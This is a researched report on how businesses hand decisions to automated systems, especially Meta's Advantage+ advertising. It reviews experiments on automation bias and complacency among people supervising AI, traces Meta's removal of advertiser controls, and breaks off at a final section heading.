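# Over-reliance on automated systems and the loss of human control in business decisions

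## How businesses hand decisions to automated systems

Businesses have automated some of their decisions for decades. A reorder rule in a warehouse system determines when to buy more stock, and a credit score determines, or nearly determines, who gets a loan. Automated systems now also set prices, judge insurance claims, buy advertising and, in a few recent trials, run a whole shop. Over-reliance means depending on such a system more than its performance warrants. This matters to a business because it remains accountable for the decisions it hands over and bears any losses that result.

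Advertising is the clearest example of this handover. Suppose a garden furniture shop opens an account with a large advertising platform, chooses website sales as its goal and sets a budget of $200 a day. In the past, someone at the shop or its agency would have chosen the audience, written the advertisement, picked the photograph, decided where and when it would run, and set the most the shop would pay for a click. They would also have split the budget between several versions and dropped the ones that did badly. The platform now does all of this. It also counts the sales and decides which of them to credit to the advertisement, a decision that is easy to overlook. The shop still sets the goal and the daily budget, and it can stop the campaign.

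Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, describes nearly complete automation as the aim of Meta's advertising business. In Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*, he says a business would state its objective, say what it will pay and connect its bank account, and Meta would do the rest. A longer version in MediaPost's *All AI TV Advertising Needs For Creative, Measurement* adds that the business needs no creative work, target group or measurement "except to be able to read the results that we spit out". Media buyers interviewed for Marketing Brew's *How Meta’s AI push is changing ad creation* (2026) thought full automation was much further off than the end of 2026, the date Meta had reportedly given. Meta is still moving in that direction. *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026) describes a product for which advertisers supply only context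 and guidance. Meta's new terms nonetheless make advertisers solely responsible for the edits its AI makes to their advertisements, according to *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo, 2026).

### Stages of delegation

Businesses differ in how much of a decision they hand to a system, and the garden shop is near the end of the scale where the system acts alone. Suppose a business regularly decides whether to move $1,000 of the week's budget from one advertisement to another. If the system only advises, it produces a report showing that the second advertisement sells more, and a person decides how much money to move, if any. If it proposes changes, it drafts the transfer and waits for someone to approve it. If it acts under supervision, it moves the money itself while a person watches a dashboard and can reverse the change. If it acts alone, it moves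 the money and nobody looks, except perhaps at a monthly total.

Two common terms divide this scale. With a human in the loop, a person must make or approve each decision before it takes effect, which covers systems that advise or propose. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. If everyone is too busy to review decisions for a week, the first arrangement halts them and the second lets them all through.

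An organisation chart can also show a person approving a system's decisions when, in practice, the system acts alone. Someone who approves 600 proposals in a morning gives only nominal review, which is approval without the time, information or authority to refuse.

### How far firms have gone

In the consultancy McKinsey's yearly survey on companies' use of AI, 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. *The state of AI in 2026* defines agents as systems built on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) that plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves. "Scaling" is the step above experimenting and piloting. The figures are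 self-reports from a survey of 1,719 people at all levels, taken in May and June 2026. They measure how widely firms have rolled agents out, not how much an agent may do without asking, so a firm whose agents sort IT requests counts the same as one whose agents set prices.

In the *2026 Outlook Study* (2026) from the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the American trade body for digital advertising, two-thirds of 205 US decision-makers on the buying side expected to put more time or resources into agentic ad buying in 2026 than in 2025. The study also reports much higher figures for specific tasks, such as 93% for performance analysis and 82% for budget allocation, but these combine people who already use agents for the task with people who think they are likely to. Neither result shows how many buyers currently use agents.

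IAB's *2026 Digital Video Ad Spend & Strategy Report* (2026) comes closer. It surveyed 360 US video ad buyers in February and March 2026. Of these, 21% had agentic AI live in at least some campaigns, 20% were testing it or had tested it, 25% expected to test it or go live within the year, and 28% were still investigating. The survey excluded anyone who spent less than $1 million on advertising in 2025, so its results don't apply to the garden shop.

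That 21% is far below the figure in McKinsey's *The agentic advertising economy* (2026), which draws on a survey of 182 US media buyers. More than 90% of advertisers in that report said they use AI to plan media, set budgets, optimise targeting and generate creative work. McKinsey most likely asked about AI of every kind, including tools that only advise, while the IAB asked about agents that work with little or no human intervention. If so, most large advertisers have a system that advises or proposes, and perhaps a fifth have let one act. In the McKinsey survey, 42% of respondents named reliance on "black box optimization" as a key risk. Buyers also disagree on a remedy. According to IAB's *Business Outcomes Are Just the Beginning* (2026), 40% of video buyers want humans in the loop, 36% want an audit trail of what the agents did, and 31% want limits on what agents can do.

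### Moving along the scale without deciding to

A firm can move from taking a system's advice to letting it act unsupervised without anyone having proposed the change. This usually starts when the system does well early on and the firm checks its proposals less often. Suppose that checking one proposal costs $2 of somebody's time and catches every mistake. If one proposal in 20 is wrong, checking saves money as long as the average mistake costs more than $40. If the system improves until one in 200 is wrong, that threshold rises to $400. Checking less as the system improves is therefore often reasonable. However, the firm knows the error rate only because it checks. Once it stops, it relies on the last rate it measured, although its products, its market or the software itself may have changed since.

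People may also be persuaded by how AI helps them personally. In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had had any effect on operating profit, about the same share as the year before.

Staff cuts make this change hard to reverse, because a business that wants people to approve each proposal again has to hire replacements for those who used to make the decisions. It is unclear how common this is. Among respondents whose organisations use AI, 14% said it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year, compared with the 32% who had predicted this in the previous survey. Now 39% predict it for the coming year, but the earlier overestimate suggests that this figure may also be too high.

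Vendors' default settings can hand a firm's decisions to automated systems without the firm choosing this. Hayley Owen, a group media director at the agency Deutsch, told Marketing Brew that her team is constantly looking for new features that Meta has switched on without telling them. A Meta spokesperson replied that since March 2026, when an advertiser opts out of the automated creative tools in Advantage+, Meta's suite for automating advertising, that choice is saved for future campaigns. The reply suggests that advertisers previously had to opt out again for each campaign. This evidence comes from a few interviews, but it is firsthand, and Meta's reply largely supports it.

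Human approval becomes a greater disadvantage when competitors act faster. A manager who approves prices once a day loses little if rivals also reprice daily, but loses a good deal once they start repricing every ten minutes. IAB adds milder pressure by telling its readers that those who adopt AI with more urgency will have an advantage, though this is only a trade body's forecast.

Finally, some targets reward throughput. Aaron Edwards, who runs the marketing agency The Charles Group, told Marketing Brew that a client requested 300 separate ads, which grew to 1,000 once his team worked out versions for four types of customer. Reviewing 1,000 ads at two minutes each takes more than 33 hours. If a firm counts ads launched or claims closed, every careful refusal counts as lost output, and reviewers learn to approve what they are shown.

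### Delegating a task and delegating strategy

A firm delegates a task when it has decided what it wants and can check whether it got it. Strategy is deciding what the firm wants, including which goal to pursue, which customers to serve and what price to charge. A firm can hand strategy to an automated system while believing it has delegated only a task, even though the two are easy to distinguish in theory.

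Suppose a garden shop spends $200 a day on an advertising platform and asks for as many sales as possible. The platform's system finds that bargain hunters buy folding chairs readily, while people who might want a $3,000 teak table take weeks to decide, so it shows folding chairs to bargain hunters. Sales rise, and after a year the shop has become a discount seller of folding chairs, which nobody there chose. The system did what the shop asked, but sales were only a proxy for what the owner wanted, presumably a profitable shop with returning customers, and the system decided everything the request didn't specify.

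Letting an automated system choose a firm's customers is not always a mistake. A platform may well predict better than a small shop who is likely to buy garden furniture, and many small shops never had much of a customer strategy to lose. But a firm that hands over this choice needs its own measure, such as profit per customer, because the platform's count of sales will not show whether the choice was a good one.

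Large buyers seem to divide decisions between people and agents differently. In IAB's task-by-task figures, 82% use or are likely to use agents for allocating and pacing budgets, but only 45% for negotiating and executing direct deals with sellers of advertising space. IAB interprets this as buyers keeping human control over relationships and high-risk choices. That interpretation fits the deals but fits the budgets less well, since how a firm splits its budget largely determines which products it promotes and to whom.

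### The people left in charge

Much of what goes wrong when a person supervises a machine comes from automation bias and automation complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a claims clerk might follow a system's recommendation to deny a claim despite having a doctor's letter that supports it. Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system less because it is usually right. After hundreds of correct recommendations, the same clerk might stop opening the doctors' letters.

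In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that over-reliance on automation and the loss of human control result from the job itself rather than from lazy staff. She wrote about process plants, with some examples from aircraft flight decks.

1. The designer regards the human operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection, plus two general duties: to watch the machine and to take over when it fails.
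2. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth moves, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only watched for a long time may have slipped back into the second group. Yet the moment for taking over comes when something is already wrong, and that calls for more skill than usual.
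3. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day were living off the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.
4. An operator also needs a picture of the present state of the process. Manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for it. A person who has to deal with a sudden fault gets no such half hour.
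5. Watching is no easier. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve it, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.
6. The firm installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. The person therefore cannot check its decisions one by one, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear what that verdict rests on. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task".

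In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people. A firm that looks only at its wage bill will tend to invest the least in training for these systems.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument based largely on other people's studies, and not all of it applies to office work. Buying advertising does not involve controlling equipment by hand, and there is usually more time to respond. Bainbridge also says that systems should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap, and pausing a campaign takes one click. Her points about knowledge apply much better. A media buyer who has not chosen an audience for three years is like an operator who has only watched the process. Her passing remark that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating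 for it until the trend is beyond control also applies. If a bidding system responds to weakening demand by paying more for each click, it will hold sales steady for some time, and the shop's sales figures will not show the weaker demand.

An organisation has lost control of a system, as the term is used here, when it can no longer see what the system does, judge it by the organisation's own measure, change or stop it in time, or manage without it. This can happen even when the system is working exactly as its makers intended. Writers on AI safety often use the phrase differently, to mean that an AI system acts against the wishes of everyone responsible for it. An organisation can also lose one of the four abilities while keeping the others. The garden shop can stop its campaign in under a minute, but if the platform brings in nine out of ten customers and nobody at the shop remembers how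 to find them any other way, the shop cannot manage without it.

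## Experiments on people who supervise reliable machines

Psychologists can test Bainbridge's claim that people are bad at watching machines that rarely fail. They give someone a machine to supervise, arrange for it to make mistakes, and count how many the person catches. An early experiment used a flight simulator, and later ones had recruiters, consultants and programmers work with AI systems. People missed many of the mistakes in nearly all of these experiments, but it is much less clear that they were careless. In one of the best-known business experiments, participants would have scored higher if they had always followed the machine's recommendations.

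### Dividing attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people work on a PC flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The share it detected was constant for some participants, either high or low, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant condition were catching far fewer of the routine's misses than those in the changing condition.

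When monitoring was the only task, participants caught the routine's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. This suggests that people can watch a machine well enough, at least for a short session, but stop when other work competes for their attention. That matters more for an office than the headline result does, because a marketing manager who supervises an automated campaign nearly always has other work. The constant-reliability condition also included a routine that was steadily poor, so people may relax around a predictable machine even when it isn't a good one.

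In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research that followed and attributed both complacency and automation bias to where people direct their attention. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to the one that the machine seems to be handling. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. They also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. A firm therefore can't assume that assigning an experienced employee, or adding a second one, solves the problem.

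### Recruiters who overruled a good adviser

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard Business School, studied the question in hiring rather than in cockpits. He hired 181 professional recruiters online at their usual hourly rates and gave each of them 44 job applications. They decided whom to interview for a software job, judging only by mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how good each applicant was at mathematics. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20.

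He randomly assigned each recruiter to have no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was always right. He told them roughly how accurate their AI was. They judged four applications alone and eight with the AI, learning after each whether they had been correct, and then 32 more without feedback. Only the last 32 counted. He excluded 19 people who had failed an attention check. The table below adds Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without AI.

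| AI provided | AI's own accuracy | Share of its advice followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 72.3% | 20 |
| Weaker | about 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| Better | about 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Perfect | 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concluded that recruiters with the better AI had become inattentive, because they followed it more, spent less time and did worse than recruiters with the weaker one. The difference in time is large and statistically significant, but the difference in correct decisions is one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker AI did more clearly better only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, and that difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

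The time recruiters spent on each application doesn't quite fit the metaphor either. Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as those with no AI. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent 50% longer, perhaps because they were trying to reconcile their own view with advice they had been told to doubt.

Popular accounts have overstated the result. In Dell'Acqua's tables, recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those with none, though the difference was not significant. But Mollick, who also worked on the consulting experiment below, wrote in his book *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

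Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, drew the opposite lesson from the same figures, arguing that firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive. The better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, but recruiters lowered this to 74% because they overruled correct recommendations more often than they fixed wrong ones. Recruiters with the weaker AI neither raised nor lowered its accuracy. The results for the perfect AI also support Collins's argument. Its users had read that it was right in more than 99% of cases, yet they overruled it often enough to lower accuracy by 15 percentage points.

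Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions said the better AI performed "very well" and the weaker one "well", and their wording differed in several other ways, so it's unclear whether recruiters responded to the percentages or the wording. He is more optimistic about the result for time, which seems right. The experiment is good evidence that people work harder when told to expect more mistakes, but weak evidence that the extra work helps.

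Recruiters who claimed considerable experience in hiring gained about 11 points from the perfect AI, compared with 17 for the others. With the weaker AI, the experienced recruiters gained 3 points and the others almost nothing. Dell'Acqua's interpretation is that experienced people think for themselves, which helps if the machine is mediocre and hurts if it is excellent. The subgroups are small, but this reading is plausible, and it implies that a firm can't tell whether an expert's overrides are useful without knowing how accurate the machine is by itself.

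### Whether two judges are better than one

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Across 370 measured effects, people working with AI did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were in tasks where people made decisions, and the combination did significantly better in tasks where they created something, such as a piece of text.

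The average combines two patterns, which help to explain the recruiters' results. When the AI alone was better than the people alone, the combination did worse than the AI because people overruled it in the wrong places. When the people were better, the combination tended to beat both. This makes sense if people who are good at a task are also good at spotting the AI's mistakes.

The comparison is demanding, and a firm may have reasons besides accuracy for keeping a person, such as a legal duty or a need for someone who can explain the decision. A combination can also do worse than the better of the two alone and still improve on what the firm had before. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were more accurate with AI than without it, taking all three versions together. If the firm's realistic choice is between recruiters with AI and recruiters without it, the fact that the AI did better alone is irrelevant.

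A well-known experiment at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) goes against the second half of Vaccaro's pattern, because people who were good at a task became worse at it with AI. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, studied consultants using GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The "frontier" divides tasks the AI can do from tasks it can't, and it is "jagged" because two tasks that look equally hard to a person may fall on different sides. The researchers first released the work in September 2023, but it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal only in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). The results are therefore about an old model, though the findings about human behaviour may be less dated.

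*Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a published summary, describes an experiment with 758 consultants, about 7% of BCG's staff at their level. The consultants worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. One group of tasks, which concerned developing and launching a product, was inside the frontier of what the AI could do well. On these, consultants with AI completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality than those without it.

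The other task was a business case that the consultants could solve only by comparing a spreadsheet with interview notes. Mollick says the team selected it carefully so that the AI couldn't reach the correct answer. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 60% and 71% in the two groups with AI.

So most consultants could solve the problem on their own, and many who got it wrong with the tool would probably have got it right without it. This is closer to automation bias than to the complacency seen in the flight simulator, because the consultants had the evidence in front of them and accepted a convincing analysis that contradicted it. The result doesn't show how often this happens at work, because the researchers deliberately looked for a task the model would get wrong. The effect also didn't depend on the tool having a long record of success. The tool helped greatly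 on one task and did harm on another, and the consultants had no reliable way to tell which kind of task they were facing.

### Checks that miss the fault

In the hiring experiment, the AI gave advice and a person made the decision. An AI agent hands over finished work, which changes what the person has to check. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI and then observed 36 people overseeing a coding agent. Each participant had six short programming tasks. They asked the agent to write a function, and they could read, run or edit the code or question the agent about it. They handed the work over once it had passed a set of automatic checks, which the researchers had warned them covered only basic functionality.

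The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it was wrong and failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two it was wrong but passed. People readily noticed the visible failures but found and fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a result. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost equally confident when they had caught the defect, so a manager would have learned very little by asking how sure they were.

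In 65 of the 71 cases, these people did more than the compulsory checks, and 37 of the 43 misses came after this extra effort. One task shows how extra checks could miss an error. The agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

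Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each attempt broke down:

- In 6 cases the participant relied on the compulsory checks alone.
- In 23 cases the extra checking stayed general, for example asking the agent to "check" its own work.
- In 5 cases the participant tested a real requirement, but not the one that the code broke.
- In 5 cases the test exposed the defect and the participant didn't realise it.
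- In 4 cases the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

A supervisor who checked only whether people were active would have passed nearly everyone. People who caught a defect spent longer on the task, an average of 10.8 minutes against 5.8, though part of that gap must be the time it takes to repair code. They also spent more of that time not typing, presumably reading or thinking. Eye movements, heart rate and the amount of typing did not reliably predict who would succeed.

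Knowledge of the subject helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. The advanced programmers still missed over four in ten defects, consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that expertise doesn't make people immune to over-reliance, but the study included only seven advanced programmers.

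Another result resembles the one from the flight simulator. Participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct piece of work came in between. If this result holds up, a single success undoes most of the alertness that a failure produces. The researchers treat it as suggestive because the 11 cases came from only six people and the tasks varied widely in difficulty.

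After seeing which of their first three solutions were wrong, participants fixed 51% of the hidden defects in the second half, up from 28% in the first. The number who did extra checking stayed the same, and they improved mainly by recognising a defect when they saw evidence of it. Their confidence hardly changed. The improvement could be due to the feedback, to practice, or to knowing by then that the experiment contained traps.

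### When checking less is reasonable

None of this shows that checking less is a mistake. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, say over-reliance is commonly defined as adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating when one shouldn't. By the first part of that definition, anyone who accepts a wrong answer has over-relied, even if catching the error would have taken far more effort than it was worth. They also point to models in which people weigh how accurate they think the system is, how accurate they think they are, and what is at stake. Time and attention are limited, so someone who checks everything thoroughly has less of both for the cases that matter.

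The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they did this deliberately. They checked important work and let trivial work through, and several had relaxed after seeing the system do well. Dell'Acqua turned the same reasoning into a small mathematical model, in which a perfectly rational recruiter makes more mistakes with a better AI.

A candidate is either good or not, and a proportion *p* of candidates are good. The AI gives each one a score *s* between 0 and 1. Its precision is a number *a*. When *a* is 1 the scores are pure noise, and as *a* grows, good candidates' scores crowd towards 1 and weak candidates' scores towards 0. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a candidate with score *s* is good:

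P(good | *s*) = *p*·*s*^(*a*−1) / [*p*·*s*^(*a*−1) + (1−*p*)·(1−*s*)^(*a*−1)]

The recruiter can follow the score, or investigate the candidate at a cost *C* and learn the truth. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0, so checking is worthwhile only if the chance of being wrong without it is greater than *C*. This happens when P(good | *s*) lies between *C* and 1−*C*. Outside that range, the recruiter does best to trust the score.

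Suppose that half the candidates are good, a check costs $10 and a mistake costs $100, so *C* is 0.1. With *a* = 2, the AI by itself is right 75% of the time. The recruiter checks every score between 0.1 and 0.9, so 1,000 candidates require 800 checks and result in 10 mistakes, at a total cost of $9,000. With *a* = 3, the AI is right 87.5% of the time, and the recruiter checks only scores between 0.25 and 0.75, which means about 406 checks and 16 mistakes. Mistakes rise by more than half, but the total cost falls to about $5,600. An experimenter who counted only the mistakes would call this complacency, even though the firm is better off with the more accurate AI.

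The conclusion changes if the recruiter and the firm have different costs. Suppose a bad hiring decision costs the firm $1,000, but the recruiter still acts as though it cost $100 because someone else will deal with the consequences. The firm then loses $18,000 with the weaker AI and about $19,700 with the better one. The recruiter is behaving just as rationally as before, but decides how much to check without paying for the errors.

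Dell'Acqua assumed, to keep the mathematics simple, that a recruiter who makes the effort is always right. Extra checking then never makes a decision worse, and he proves that people who underrate the AI make more accurate decisions. The assumption did not hold in his own experiment, where unaided recruiters were right 72% of the time, so a recruiter who overruled an 85% accurate AI was usually replacing a better judgement with a worse one. He correctly notes that the basic tension remains if effort merely improves accuracy, but checking helps only if effort improves on the machine's accuracy.

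The programmers' confidence is also hard to explain as rational. Someone who decides that a check isn't worth the time should know that they haven't checked, and should be less sure of the result. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* mostly checked, but were wrong about what their checks had established. A person weighing time against risk could reasonably inspect only one item in ten, but would have no reason to believe that the inspection would have found a fault it had no means of detecting.

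The calculation also needs a current error rate, which a firm gets only by checking. A firm can therefore reasonably drop some checks only if it keeps doing others.

### From the experiments to the firm

Errors were common in these experiments, which probably makes people look more vigilant than they are at work. The coding agent's first attempt was wrong in four of six tasks, and the two imperfect hiring AIs were wrong in 15% and 25% of cases. An employee who approves the output of a system that fails once in 200 decisions may see nothing wrong for weeks. Participants also knew they were being studied, and those who supervised the coding agent wore eye-tracking glasses.

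The sessions were short too. Complacency took about 20 minutes to appear in the flight simulator, and the recruiters worked for about an hour. None of these experiments followed anyone through six months of supervising the same system. People might become steadily less careful over that time, or they might learn how the system tends to behave and get better at knowing what to check.

Low stakes have the opposite effect. One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks had felt unimportant, and said they would have checked a serious one more. A manager who must explain a $2 million mistake has more reason to be careful than a volunteer doing a practice exercise. But many decisions that firms automate are individually small, such as a $3 bid for a click, and people feel little pressure over each one even if the system places a million such bids.

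Employees also know their own business. Someone who handles refunds every day would probably have thought of testing a refund, and the programmers' results suggest that such knowledge matters. The recruiters had an unusual task for their job, guessing mathematical ability from a few facts about a person's life. Testing one person alone also leaves out a firm's other protections, such as a second reviewer, the accounts department and customers who complain. These catch some kinds of mistake much better than others. A customer will complain about a double charge, but when the system rejects a good applicant, usually no one learns of the error.

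Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to search 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-misses, for cases in which people had relied on an AI system without adequate checking. The number of such cases rose between 2015 and 2025 as the use of AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of all incidents. The database contains only reported incidents, so it can't be used to calculate the rate of failure per decision or settle the size of the problem.

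The experiments probably overstate how many errors a firm's employees catch when decisions are frequent, small and nearly always right. They probably understate how many employees catch when a decision is rare, expensive and in a field they know well. This is a judgement about which differences matter most, and a long study inside a working business could prove it wrong. Automated advertising mostly involves the first kind of decision. Each one costs very little and the platform makes them continuously, while the person in charge usually has other things to do.

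## Meta's automated advertising and the controls advertisers have lost

Advantage+ is Meta's name for the automated settings and campaign types that choose the audience, placement, budget split and creative work for ads on Facebook and Instagram. Supervising an Advantage+ campaign is harder than the task in the supervision experiments, where participants could inspect each piece of the machine's work. At $10 per thousand views, the garden shop's $200 a day buys 20,000 views, and the system picks a person, a version of the ad and a place to show it for each one. Nobody can review that many choices a day, so the shop can only set limits in advance and read the totals afterwards. Since early 2025, Meta has been removing limits that advertisers can set.

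### From a goal to an advertisement

A Meta campaign has three layers. The campaign sets the objective, such as sales. It contains one or more ad sets, where the advertiser chooses the audience and placement, and each ad set contains the ads. In *Explaining Advantage+*, Rijo (2026) lists three settings that an advertiser must automate before a campaign counts as Advantage+. These settings match the criteria in Meta's developer guide, *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads*.

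The advertiser must set the budget at campaign level so that the system can divide it between ad sets. The advertiser also picks a bidding strategy. Meta recommends seeking the lowest cost without a cap, but also accepts a cap on cost, a cap on bids, or a minimum return on ad spend (ROAS), which is the revenue credited to advertising divided by its cost.

The advertiser must leave the audience open, either by opting in to the automated audience or by setting a minimum age of 25 or lower and not restricting viewers to a particular list. Only location and minimum age reliably limit who sees the ads, and the system treats the advertiser's other audience choices as suggestions. If a garden shop asks for women over 50 who like gardening, the system can still show its ads to 30-year-old men when it predicts that they will buy. *Detailed Targeting Is Mostly a Suggestion (And Other Updates)*, by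 the Meta advertising specialist Jon Loomer, describes detailed targeting in the same way.

A placement is a spot where ads appear, such as the Facebook feed or Instagram Stories. Advertisers can't exclude any placement from an Advantage+ campaign, so their ads may run anywhere on Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, Threads and the Audience Network, which places ads in other companies' apps. Every ad set in the campaign must use automated placements, which are the default, but only one has to use the automated audience (Meta, 2025).

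If the advertiser turns off any one of the three, even by excluding a single placement, the whole campaign loses its Advantage+ status. Since a redesign that Meta announced in May 2025, a campaign enters Advantage+ automatically when its settings qualify, as PPC Land, the trade news site that Rijo founded, reported at the time. An owner who accepts the defaults can therefore end up with an Advantage+ campaign without asking for one.

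Once the campaign is live, Meta's systems choose an ad each time someone opens a page with room for one.

1. A retrieval system called Andromeda cuts tens of millions of candidate ads to a few thousand. MediaPost's *Meta Discloses 'Andromeda' Ad Retrieval* describes this as the first stage of several. It has to finish while the page loads, and Meta (2024) explained that this time limit, together with the number of ads, makes the stage very demanding on hardware. At launch Meta claimed a 6% improvement in recall, meaning that retrieval missed fewer of the ads worth considering.
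2. A larger model called GEM ranks the ads that are left.
3. An auction settles which ad appears, based on the bids and on how likely the person is to respond.

Andromeda and GEM also serve campaigns outside Advantage+. Advertisers who turn the automation off get some settings back, but Meta's models still select who sees the ad within those settings.

Andromeda has changed how ad buyers work. They used to match one ad to one carefully chosen group. According to the agencies that Marketing Brew interviewed, buyers now upload a variety of ads for a broad audience, and Meta's AI chooses which message to show each person. Aaron Edwards of The Charles Group said many marketers respond by making huge numbers of small variations, when a few completely different ideas work better. If he is right, the content of the ads is now a buyer's main influence over who sees them.

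Meta can also change the content of ads. In June 2026 it added features that turn a still photograph into a short animation, adjust a video's colours, or extend a video beyond its original edges to fill a taller screen. Developers can accept or refuse each one for each ad, according to Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026).

### How control passed to the platform

Apple gave Meta a reason to automate. Meta used to track people from an ad to a purchase using an identifier on their phones, but in April 2021 Apple's iOS 14.5 removed most of those identifiers. Meta then had to estimate which ads led to sales. Rijo argues that this took more data and computing power than any single advertiser had. That seems right for choosing an audience. A shop that sells five tables a week would need months to learn whether older women respond better than younger men, while Meta can learn from every furniture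 seller at once.

Apple's change is a much weaker explanation for the loss of control over placements, because an advertiser can decide without tracking data that it doesn't want its ads in mobile games.

The dates below come mainly from Rijo's guide and PPC Land's longer account of the 2026 removals. The Keyword's *Meta to remove detailed targeting options in Ads Manager* (2025) covers the January 2026 change. Farah and Jain (2026) announced the July change on Meta's behalf in *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0*.

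| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | Meta gathers its existing automated options under the name Advantage |
| August 2022 | Meta launches Advantage+ shopping campaigns worldwide |
| January 2025 | Advertisers lose the option to exclude people by interests and similar traits |
| May 2025 | Meta announces that campaigns will enter Advantage+ automatically if their settings qualify |
| October 2025 | A new default lets up to 5% of the budget reach each excluded placement in sales and leads campaigns |
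| January 2026 | Ad sets that still use certain merged targeting options stop running |
| February 2026 | Meta confirms that its new campaign structure has no cap on spending on existing customers |
| July 2026 | Meta closes the Instagram Explore placement and moves the spending to others automatically |
| August to October 2026 | Advertisers lose placement exclusions in the ad sets of most types of campaign |

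In October 2025, Meta weakened placement exclusions, which it later began to remove. PPC Land reported that advertisers who excluded placements in sales and leads campaigns saw a box labelled "Allow limited spend to excluded placements". The box was ticked by default. It allowed up to 5% of the budget to go to each excluded placement, so a garden shop with a daily budget of $200 that excluded four placements could still spend up to $40 a day on them.

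A defensible reason for such an option is that a system can't learn whether a placement works without trying it. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Meta tightens ad API rules, expands AI-driven targeting with new placement flexibility* presents limited spending as a middle ground for advertisers who want manual control or whose compliance rules prevent full automation. It may suit the first group, but a compliance rule that forbids a placement presumably forbids spending even 5% on it.

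Some changes also affected what advertisers could see. From August 2026, software that requests results by device, by hour in the viewer's time zone, or by how often people saw an ad may receive no data for some accounts until an administrator requests those reports in Ads Manager, Meta's tool for running campaigns. Past results are still available after the request, but someone has to know the reports exist to request them.

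Meta has also added a few controls. Since October 2026, advertisers using its programming interface have been able to set age and gender for an individual ad or for one picture within it, though PPC Land noted when the feature first surfaced that these settings might be suggestions. For housing, job and financial ads, developers who narrow the audience themselves must now state explicitly whether they want the automated audience. This prevents accidental delegation better than a default would, because the campaign can't go ahead until somebody chooses.

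### Why a 90% bid cut is not a block

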